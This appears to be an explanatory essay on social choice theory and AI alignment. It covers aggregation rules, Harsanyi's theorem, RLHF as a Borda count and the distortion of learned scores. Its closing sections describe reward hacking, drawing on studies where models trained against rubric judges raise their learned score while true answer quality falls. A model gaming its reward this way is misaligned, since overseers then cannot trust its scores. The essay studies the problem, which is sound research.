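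The theorem shows only that a voter can gain by lying in some situation, and such situations might be rare. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues proved that, with three options, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options. But a voter still has to know roughly how others will answer to be sure of gaining from a lie, and few people would know that in a large confidential survey.

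Planners could remove any reason to lie by drawing one person's ballot at random and adopting that person's first choice. A ballot would matter only if it were drawn, and then it alone would decide the outcome. Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that with three or more options, this is essentially the only rule that gives nobody a reason to lie and never selects something everyone ranks below another option. Some ballots can be more likely to be drawn than others, but those chances can't depend on people's answers. The drawback is that everyone may prefer another option to the draw. For the resident and the farmer, the draw gives A half the time, C half the time and B never. If their scores also describe their attitudes to gambles, both would rather have B, because they each value the draw at 0.5, while the resident values B at 0.53 and the farmer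 values it at 0.57.

These results assume that people might have any preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that everyone uses a weighted sum and that a system decides many separate cases. If people vote on each case, nobody gains by voting against their own preference, because each vote affects only that case. But votes ignore how strongly people feel, so a majority that barely cares can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. The result depends on the cases being separate, which they are not when, for example, a vote to send the only free ambulance to one call changes what is possible for the next.

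### One metric against another

Resident 3's ranking of C, A, B is impossible if everyone judges the ambulance policies by a weighted sum of lives and remote coverage. Preferring C to A requires a weight on lives below 0.5, and preferring A to B requires one above 0.545. Only four strict rankings are possible:

| Weight on lives | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.444 | C, B, A |
| 0.444 to 0.5 | B, C, A |
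| 0.5 to 0.545 | B, A, C |
| Above 0.545 | A, B, C |

Nobody puts B last, so if we line the policies up as A, B, C, each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting never cycles. If we order the people by where their favourites fall on the line, the winner is the middle person's favourite.

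Any two policies tie at no more than one value of the weight w. Everyone with a weight above that value prefers one policy and everyone with a weight below it prefers the other, so the majority always includes the person with the middle weight.

The median can differ from the average. If five residents have weights of 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.90 and 0.95, the average is 0.584, which selects A. The median is 0.42, which selects C, and three of the five prefer C to each of the other policies. The median also removes the reason to exaggerate. The two residents with high weights could claim a weight of 1 without changing the median, and claiming less than 0.42 would only move it further from their own weights. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because it left open, as Moreno and Walker note, whether rules could do better when the options have a natural structure, such as an order.

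With an even number of people, there may be no single middle weight. The economist Hervé Moulin solves this by adding an imaginary "phantom" voter. If the planners give the phantom a weight of 0.5, the median of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 selects B, and neither the resident nor the farmer can change this by exaggerating. But if the planners choose 0.6, A wins, so with only two real people on opposite sides, the planners' choice of phantom weight determines the outcome.

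A larger risk is that residents' preferences don't fit the restriction. A resident might rank the policies C, A, B because they think B spreads the ambulances too thinly to serve anyone well. If planners fit a weighted sum to this resident's answers, the fitted weight will produce one of the four permitted rankings instead. The cycle then disappears from the planners' model, even though the disagreement that caused it remains. Discussion may sometimes bring real preferences closer to a single line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that it does.

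### A third metric

Adding cost can bring cycles back even if everyone uses a weighted sum. Suppose A is the cheapest policy, C is in the middle, and B is the most expensive because it needs crews in both towns and villages. On a scale of savings from 0 to 1, A scores 1, C scores 0.5 and B scores 0. Three people then weigh lives, coverage and savings differently:

| Weights on lives, coverage, savings | A | B | C | Ranking |
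|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.50 | A, C, B |
| 0.52, 0.48, 0 | 0.52 | 0.548 | 0.48 | B, A, C |
| 0.30, 0.70, 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.70 | C, B, A |

Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. The three people no longer fall along a line, so nobody is in the middle on every comparison. A study with six metrics, like the one on heart transplants, can't rely on Black's result.

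As a partial replacement, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) show in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. A service that required a 64% majority for any change could therefore adopt that favourite and keep it. But it might also keep a policy that 63% of people would replace. The guarantee also doesn't cover every group. In the table, the average weights select C, yet two of the three people (67%) prefer A.

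### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Arrow's conditions prevent a rule from taking into account how strongly anyone feels. A resident who slightly prefers A counts as much as a farmer whose survival could depend on whether C is chosen. Arrow thought it was meaningless to compare strength of feeling between people, and when he restated his theorem he wrote that the difficulty arises "if we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility".

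In 1970 Amartya Sen worked out how much information would be enough. Knowing the size of each person's own preferences doesn't help by itself. The unit of a cardinal score is arbitrary, so the resident's preferences stay the same if we double all of the resident's scores. If nobody can compare the resident's unit with the farmer's, a rule must give the same result before and after the doubling, and Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility then returns. Adding scores fails this test:

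| Total score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident (w = 0.7) plus farmer (w = 0.3) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | B |
| Resident's scores doubled | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.30 | A |
| Farmer's scores doubled | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.70 | C |

Each policy wins once, although neither person's preferences have changed. If there is a fact about how the resident's gains compare with the farmer's, it fixes the relative size of the units, and at most one of these rows is right. Planners who can compare people in this way may add up gains, or they may compare how well off people are and favour whoever is worst off. Arrow's theorem rules out neither method, so the choice between them is ethical.

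Grades may offer a way round the comparison, but only if everyone means the same thing by them. People could call each policy "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the planners could rank policies by their median grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that rules of this kind meet versions of Arrow's conditions that use grades instead of rankings. Arrow later acknowledged that his framework had left grades out. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "good", however, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

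### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if planners can compare different people's scores, they need a reason to add them instead of combining them in another way. John Harsanyi offered one in 1955. Greaves sets out its three assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The third is that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it better, it is better overall. It follows that the overall score is a sum of the individuals' scores, if we choose each person's unit suitably.

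An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose the town and the countryside can either toss a coin for a new ambulance, with the winner scoring 1 and the loser 0, or share it and score 0.5 each. The resident and the farmer each expect 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent, and the third assumption requires the two plans to be equally good overall. A formula that scores every outcome by its worse-off person violates this assumption, because it gives the coin toss 0 and sharing 0.5. Adding the two people's scores satisfies it, because both plans get 1.

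Someone who cares about equality may think the formula is right here and the assumption wrong, because the coin toss always leaves one community with nothing. Greaves acknowledges that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the assumption. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the conditions for gambles to the overall ranking. If it is equally good to give a single kidney to either of two patients, those conditions imply that tossing a coin between them is as good as giving it to the first, but many people would think the coin toss fairer.

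Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but the scores in the theorem come from choices between gambles. Suppose a resident's choices give C a score of 0.75, with A at 0 and B at 1. C might be three quarters of the way from A to B in how good it is for the resident, or it might be only halfway and the resident might dislike taking risks. Under the theorem, planners add up scores that mix well-being with attitudes to risk, and it doesn't show that the total measures well-being.

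Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" probably had no exact scale before decision theory, so his scores had no separate quantity to misrepresent. On her view, choices between gambles are a legitimate way to make the word precise, and the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". This is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, but a planner still has to decide whether a person's caution should affect how much an ambulance policy counts as helping them.

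Neither side's argument determines how much each person should count. The theorem allows any positive units, so all three rows of the table above are compatible with it. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify using weighted sums of people's scores, and leave the choice of weights to the system's designer.

### Weights that sum to one

Planners often make this choice without noticing. In the heart-transplant study, as in the ambulance example, each person's weights on the metrics sum to 1, so an option that is worst on every metric scores 0 for everybody and one that is best on every metric scores 1. When planners add or average these scores, they treat the step from worst to best as equally important for everyone, whether a farmer who lives an hour from a hospital or a resident who lives next door to one.

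Another common method gives each person's favourite among the available policies a score of 1 and their least favourite a score of 0. The two methods can select different policies. Suppose the town resident has a weight of 0.7 on lives and a neighbour has a weight of 0.46:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, weights sum to 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Neighbour, weights sum to 1 | 0.46 | 0.554 | 0.54 |
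| Total | **1.16** | 1.084 | 0.84 |
| Resident, stretched to 0–1 | 1 | 0.575 | 0 |
| Neighbour, stretched to 0–1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Total | 1 | **1.575** | 0.85 |

The neighbour sees little difference between the policies, so if the weights sum to 1, the neighbour has little influence and A wins. Stretching the scores makes the neighbour's small differences count as much as the resident's large ones, and B wins. The stretched scores also depend on which policies are available.

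Planners can defend making each person's weights sum to 1 as a way of giving everyone an equal say, much as each citizen has one vote. They should defend it as a moral principle about influence, because the survey hasn't measured whether people have equally much at stake. Leaving the scores unadjusted is also a decision about influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, which gives larger numbers to people who answer consistently. Adding those numbers lets consistent people count for more, as though consistency showed how much they cared.

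### Judgments and their reasons

Stakeholders may be reporting what they believe to be fair instead of what they want for themselves, and beliefs have to fit together logically. Suppose a panel agrees that an ambulance policy is unfair if remote patients wait much longer than others *and* the service could shorten their wait at reasonable cost. Its three members judge as follows:

| Member | Much longer waits? | Reasonable cost? | Unfair? |
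|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group can vote by majority to accept two premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when every member is consistent. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, known as the *discursive dilemma*, in courts with several judges in 1986. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, including majority voting, can treat all members equally, settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always give complete and consistent answers.

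The panel can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and ignore the reasons. If the premises are matters of fact, the case for voting on them is strong. Suppose both are true and each member has a 60% chance of being right about each, independently. In a panel of 101 people, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right about each premise and about a 96% chance of being right about both. But each member has only a 36% chance of accepting both premises, and therefore the conclusion, so a panel that voted on the conclusion would almost certainly reject it, even though it is true.

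Waiting times are facts that the panel could look up instead of voting on. Whether a cost is reasonable depends on values, so there may be no correct answer that each member has a 60% chance of finding. If there isn't, a vote on the premises could commit the panel to a verdict that two of its three members reject for defensible reasons. Planners should choose the questions for the vote before they see any answers, because otherwise, in a case like this one, they could get either verdict by choosing which question to ask.

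## How the combining rules in use treat disagreement

The heart-transplant study averaged its participants' weights. An earlier and much larger project, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), did the same for driverless cars. It used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 each. Visitors chose the less bad of two outcomes of an unavoidable accident. The victims differed in number, age, sex, health and species.

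The system learns weights for each visitor and averages them into a single set. When a car faces a dilemma, the system holds a vote using the preferences that the averaged weights imply. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the option with the highest average score at least ties for first under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never ranks an option lower for gaining support. The choice of voting rule therefore hardly matters, because averaging the weights has already settled the disagreement between visitors.

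### Averaging weights

Suppose three residents put weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 on lives saved. The average is 0.5, which selects ambulance policy B. The third resident prefers C and can get it by claiming a weight of 0.1, which lowers the average to 0.433. But the other two prefer A, and if all three exaggerate as far as possible by claiming 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.667, which selects A.

Neither of the two could have done this alone, because claims of 1, 0.6 and 0 average 0.533, which still selects B. Once both exaggerate, the third resident cannot counter them. None of the residents needs to know the others' claims before exaggerating, because a higher average never hurts someone who ranks the policies A, B, C, and a lower one never hurts someone who ranks them C, B, A.

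In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied the averaging step for a population with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same weights. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree, and at a right angle they disagree about half of all pairs of options. The averaged weights form a third arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged one, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

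For a minority of 25%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 20.5% |
| 120° | 67% | 15.9% |
| 150° | 83% | 8.8% |

Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its 25% share, and it does worse the more the groups disagree.

If the groups report strategically, the minority can lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can respond with a report that makes the average match the majority's own true weights. The majority wins every dispute in any *pure-strategy equilibrium*, a pair of definite reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. No such equilibrium exists if the groups are nearly opposite and similar in size. For a minority of 40%, this happens when the angle between the two groups' true weights is about 138°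 or more.

This model is simplified, and people in a confidential survey wouldn't know enough to calculate their best reply. But the result for honest groups doesn't depend on anyone acting strategically, and the three residents could exaggerate without calculating anything.

The usual remedies have drawbacks. Using the median of the residents' weights, 0.6, means nobody can gain by exaggerating, but it selects A straight away. In Feffer and colleagues' model, taking the median of each weight also lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority its proportional share and rewards honesty, but people commonly object that it leaves a momentous decision to chance.

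### Pooling everyone's answers

Developers of language models usually pool everyone's comparisons instead of using individual weights. They fit a single Bradley–Terry score to the pool and train the model to give answers that score well. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this amounts to. Suppose that every option can have its own score, answers are unlimited, and people compare every pair equally often. The fitted scores then rank the options by their *Borda count*, which is the share of its comparisons that each option wins. The proof is short:

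1. The best-fitting scores must predict each option's overall share of wins correctly. If the prediction for an option were too low, raising its score would improve the fit.
2. For an option with score t, the predicted share is its average chance of beating its possible opponents under the Bradley–Terry formula. This average is calculated in the same way for every option and always rises with t.
3. An option that wins a larger share must therefore have a higher score.

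(Strictly, the average also includes each option's comparison with itself, as half a win. This doesn't affect the ranking.)

Suppose 55 of 100 residents rank the ambulance policies A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A:

| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Share of wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
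| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B ranks first, and the fitted scores imply that 63% of residents would choose B over A, although 55% chose A. More data wouldn't correct this, because a single score can't describe two groups with opposite views about A.

B is still a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring widely acceptable options over those that a narrow majority strongly supports. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. Planners who fit a pooled score are using Borda's rule, perhaps without knowing it.

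They can also abandon it unknowingly. Some developers replace each split vote with the majority's answer before fitting the score. The fitted score then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both of the others, so a step that looks like data cleaning settles the choice between A and B in A's favour.

### Near-duplicates

The Borda count also depends on which options people compare. Suppose 70 residents rank the policies A, B, C and 30 rank them B, C, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A comes first. The planners then add a second version of C that moves one ambulance station a mile down the road, and everyone ranks it next to the original. A still wins 70%, but B now wins 76.7% because it beats both versions of C every time, so B comes first. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, so this reversal violates Arrow's independence condition. A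 planner who wanted B could make it win by adding versions of C.

The problem is common with language models, which can word the same answer in many ways. Paraphrases are harder to detect than exact copies, which are easy to remove. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each option by how much of the space of possible options lies nearer to it than to any other. The two versions of C would then roughly share the weight that C had alone, B's share of wins would return to about 65%, and A would win again. The correction works only if the designers can say how similar any two options are, and that may be a matter of values. For example, a change of a mile looks small on a map but is not small to someone who lives at the far end of the road.

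### How much welfare a rule can lose

Comparisons may also fail to reveal which option would do people the most good on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a rule's *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average score any option could give people to the average score of what the rule chooses. A perfect rule has a distortion of 1, while a rule with a distortion of 5 may give people only a fifth of the highest possible average score.

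The calculation assumes that each person has a score between 0 and 1 for every option and that these scores are comparable between people. Each person answers according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, with the same multiplier β on everyone's scores. The number of people is unlimited. If each of them answers only one question and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

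(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

When β is 1, this ratio is 1.08, so the best rule loses at most about 8% of the possible benefit. When β is 10, the ratio is 5, so the loss can reach 80%. A higher β means less noisy answers, which make the problem worse because someone who always picks their favourite gives no sign of how much they care.

To see where the 5 comes from, suppose that 48 people in 1,000 depend on policy A, scoring it 1 and every other policy 0. The other 952 hardly care, scoring A 0 and each of the others 0.01. If β is 10, the 48 nearly always choose A, and the 952 choose it about 47.5% of the time. A therefore wins about 500 of 1,000 comparisons against any other policy, and comparisons between the other policies also split evenly. The planners see a tie between all the policies, even though A's average score is 0.048, about 5 times the 0.0095 that each of the others averages.

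The distortion of Borda's rule, and therefore of the pooled score, can exceed this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the square of the formula above, and this square is 25 when β is 10. For large β, the worst-case distortion is at least about β, which is twice the limit.

A rule called *maximal lotteries* reaches the limit exactly. It chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would win a majority against it on average. If one option beats all the others head to head, the rule always picks it. If three residents' rankings form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, each option gets a one-third chance. The gap between this rule and the pooled score can be far larger for language models, because developers usually restrict how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Under that restriction, the pooled score's distortion can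 grow exponentially with β, while the language-model version of maximal lotteries keeps the same guarantee.

These are worst cases, and the rules may do better on real populations. The limit on every rule also applies only when each person answers one question. Someone who answers several questions may reveal that they belong to the 48, and Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. But this helps only if planners record who gave which answers. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries use only the totals for each pair, so extra questions don't improve their guarantees.

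### A random person, or a limit on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues do keep people's answers separate. They consider a system that makes many decisions, each between two options. The system's *impact* is the list of total changes its decisions produce over time in each metric, such as years of life gained. A system that tosses a coin in every case is assigned zero impact. A person's benefit is the sum of the totals in the impact, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the metric. Planners can then compare rules by their impact, without examining how the system reaches each decision.

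The rule with the highest total benefit is another form of weight averaging, because in each case it selects the option that the average weights favour. The alternatives are to vote on each case, follow a randomly chosen person, or maximise total benefit while limiting how much anyone can lose.

These can differ sharply. Suppose that in every case seven people slightly prefer option X, which is worth 1 to each of them, and three people strongly prefer option Y, which is worth 4 to each of them:

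| Rule | How often it chooses Y | Total benefit per case, compared with tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit | Always | +2.5 |
| Majority vote on each case | Never | −2.5 |
| A random person's choice | 30% of the time | −1 |
| Highest total, with nobody worse off than under coin tosses | Half the time | 0 |

Meeting the limit on harm means giving up a lot here, because the two groups want opposite things in every case. Any system that chooses Y more than half the time leaves the seven worse off than coin tosses would, and any system that chooses Y less than half the time leaves the three worse off.

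Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random person can lose nearly all of the possible benefit in situations like the one in the table, where a few people care a great deal and most slightly prefer the opposite. They then measured the loss using real answers. The kidney data include answers from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues. The food data come from 19 stakeholders of the charity 412 Food Rescue, who chose between possible recipients of donated food. The language-model data come from 2,387 people who compared models' answers, and the trolley data come from Moral Machine.

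| Decisions | Average size of the majority | Benefit lost by following a random person | Answers each person's weights predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 70.5% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is measured against the rule with the highest total benefit, and it grows as majorities shrink. It stayed limited because the worst-case pattern didn't occur in the kidney and food data, where most people agreed on which attributes should count in a candidate's favour and differed mainly on how much they should count.

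The trolley result is the least reliable. The fitted weights predicted only 60.1% of people's other answers, when guessing would get 50%, so the model may have badly misestimated the benefits that the 41.8% describes. Those people had answered 69 questions each on average, compared with 14 in the original project, so that project's weights for individual visitors were probably even less accurate, though averaging over a million people would cancel some of the errors.

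Adding squared terms to make the formula more flexible didn't change the results much. It clearly improved predictions only on the kidney data set, where a system that ignored the squared terms would lose about 1% of the total benefit. On the other data sets, it would lose at most 4%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested limits on harm with the language-model data. Some people ended up worse off than under coin tosses, whether the system maximised total benefit, used a pooled score or followed a random person. A limit prevents this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Average benefit fell as the limit became stricter, and a small number of people accounted for most of the fall. Whoever sets the limit decides how much everyone else should give up for those few, which Wojtowicz and colleagues leave as a question of governance. A limit also doesn't stop people from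 exaggerating, because the rest of the calculation still adds up the strengths of preference they report.

Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run majority votes on each case with these data, so it is unclear how much benefit that rule would lose in practice. They do show that a pooled score can be closer to a lottery than to a vote. If a system chooses each option with the probability that the score predicts, and the cases it faces are like those in the survey, everyone's expected benefit is the same as if the system had copied a randomly chosen respondent's answer each time. If the system instead always chooses the higher-scoring option, the same score acts as Borda's rule.

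### Requirements on learned scores

Borda's rule never ranks an option below one that everybody likes less. In the proof about Borda, every option had its own score, but scores that also cover new options must be calculated from the options' features, often as a weighted sum. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof from 2024 that a weighted sum fitted by the Bradley–Terry method, or by many similar methods, can rank one option below another even when everyone prefers the first.

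Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with a one-person example. In ambulance terms, suppose a resident values a unit of coverage ten times as much as a unit of lives. Compared with today's policy, policy X adds one unit of lives, while policy Y loses 0.01 units of lives and gains 0.01 units of coverage. With weights of 0.1 for lives and 1 for coverage, X scores 0.1, Y scores 0.009 and today's policy scores 0.

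Suppose the program that fits the weights must keep their overall size fixed. Both comparisons with X involve a difference of about one unit of lives, while Y and today's policy hardly differ. The program fits the answers best by putting almost all the weight on lives, so it ranks Y below today's policy, the opposite of what the resident said. When several people disagree, the size of the weights doesn't have to be fixed. Large weights produce confident predictions that somebody's answers will contradict, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

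Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters. In this setting, a language model's answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher score. They prove that more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks, don't rule this out. Better data can help. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum will respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and the differences are all the same size, but even then it can contradict majorities.

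Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead impose the requirements by adding an adjustment to each option's weighted sum. They calculate the smallest total adjustment needed for the ranking to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can respect them all.

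The ambulance policies illustrate such an adjustment. If B reached only 68% of remote calls, no weight would put it first. Suppose all the residents still rank it first and split evenly on whether A or C comes second. At a weight of 0.5, B scores 0.475 and the others 0.5, so B needs an adjustment of just over 0.025 to come first. The adjustment is worth one life a year at this weight, and it measures how far the residents' shared view is from any that a weighted sum can represent.

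Planners can't use these adjustments for new options, because each applies only to an option that people have already judged. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises errors in the weighted sum. They tested it on rankings from 500 discussion groups. In each group, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model.

| Preferences the weighted sum reversed | New method | Bradley–Terry |
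|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Majority, but not unanimous | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| All | 1.39% | 17.51% |

The new method also ran about four times as fast. But the method was designed to reduce these reversals, and the test counted them in the same rankings that the program had used to fit the weights. With 768 weights for 2,000 statements, the program could fit those rankings closely, so the weights might do worse on new statements.

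A score that reverses everybody's preference is hard to defend, but planners may want to reverse a majority's preference, as when 55 of 100 residents prefer A to B but all 100 find B acceptable. A program that requires the score to match every majority preference would put A first, so planners should impose that requirement only if they think a narrow majority ought to prevail.

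## How optimising a learned score magnifies its errors

Optimising a combined score can select a terrible policy even if residents accept the rule that combines their preferences and the score predicts their answers very well. Suppose a score ranks 1,000 policies correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. The policies form 499,500 pairs, and the misplaced policy appears in only 999 of them, so the score predicts 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But a program that searches for the highest score will choose the worst policy every time.

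Real scores rarely have errors this large, but smaller errors also affect the choice, because a policy with an inflated score is more likely to be selected.

### Choosing the luckiest policy

Suppose ten policies are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The policy with the highest score is then the one with the largest error. Each error has a 93.3% chance of being below 1.5σ, so the chance that all ten are below it is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The largest error therefore exceeds 1.5σ about half the time, and its average is 1.54σ. With 1,000 policies, the average rises to 3.24σ.

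If σ is 0.05, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good ambulance policies will score about 0.16 too high. At a weight of 0.5 on lives, this is equivalent to overstating the lives the policy saves by about 6.5 a year.

Each policy's score is the sum of its true value and an error. When policies differ in quality, the one with the highest score usually has both a high true value and an error in its favour. If true values and errors follow bell curves of the same width, error accounts on average for half of the winner's apparent lead over the average policy, and that half should disappear once the service adopts the policy. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the true values, four fifths of the lead would disappear.

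| Policies compared | Winner's overstatement, all equally good | Winner's apparent lead, values as varied as errors | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.18σ | 1.09σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.55σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 4.58σ | 2.29σ |

In the table, a wider search still finds better policies, although the disappointment also grows. The table probably exaggerates the problem for a real score, because similar policies tend to have similar errors. For example, a score that gives coverage too much weight will overrate every policy that favours remote areas.

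Random errors of this kind reduce the benefit of searching, but they don't make a longer search harmful. A longer search does harm only if the errors grow as it goes on, which can happen when the score leaves something out or when the search reaches unfamiliar policies.

### Exhausted crews

Suppose someone proposes policy G, which saves 102 lives a year and reaches 92% of remote calls. It beats A, B and C on both metrics, so it scores highest however the two are weighted. It does this by making crews work double shifts, and within two years half of them resign. Neither metric measures exhaustion. Asking more residents the same questions wouldn't help, because their answers contain no mistakes, and anyone who saw only those two figures would prefer G.

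A search program is likely to find policies like G because rest takes up crew time. As long as crews have an hour of rest left, the service can improve a counted metric by replacing that hour with work.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world with a list of attributes, and assume that a person wants more of each but that limited resources force trade-offs. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

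A second theorem shows that when two conditions hold, this loss outweighs the gains, and the person's true utility eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each further increase in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses. The other condition is that an attribute outside the proxy can fall low enough to reduce utility that much.

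Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its overall value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. The system maximises only revenue and engagement, raising both equally while the other two fall equally. The total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

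The theorem describes the end result of optimisation, but not how soon optimisation starts to do harm. A wasteful health service could improve its counted metrics for some time without taking anything from its crews. Choosing between three existing policies may never produce an extreme result, but a thorough search through thousands of new ones comes much closer to the theorem's assumptions.

### Beyond the policies people judged

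Stakeholders mostly judge ordinary options, but the option with the highest score is often at the edge of the range they saw, or beyond it. For such options, the score depends more on the assumed formula than on the stakeholders' answers, so its errors are likely to be larger.

These larger errors also make an unfamiliar option more likely to be chosen. Suppose 1,000 familiar policies each have a true score of 0.50, and the errors in their learned scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. Ten unfamiliar policies each have a true score of 0.45, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest learned score will average about 0.565 among the familiar policies and about 0.60 among the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar policy will have the highest score overall about three times in four, although all ten are worse than the familiar ones.

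Training a language model against a learned score can have a similar effect. According to a formula given by Halpern and colleagues, the standard method in the ideal case multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number k describes how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model originally gives a certain answer 0.1% of the time, and an error in the score puts that answer 1 point above all the others, which are tied. Training raises the answer's probability to about 0.3% if k = 1 and to 96% if k = 10.

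### Evidence from language models

Language models provide the best-measured cases, because developers optimise learned scores heavily and can then grade the results in another way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a pattern that earlier research had established, in which the learned score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then declines.

Newer experiments find the same pattern with *rubrics*, which are written lists of grading criteria. A language model acts as the judge and checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is usually a weighted sum. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell,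 while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and compared each judge's decisions with those of three leading models. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

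The strong judge didn't make up for flaws in the rubrics. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving out unwanted content.

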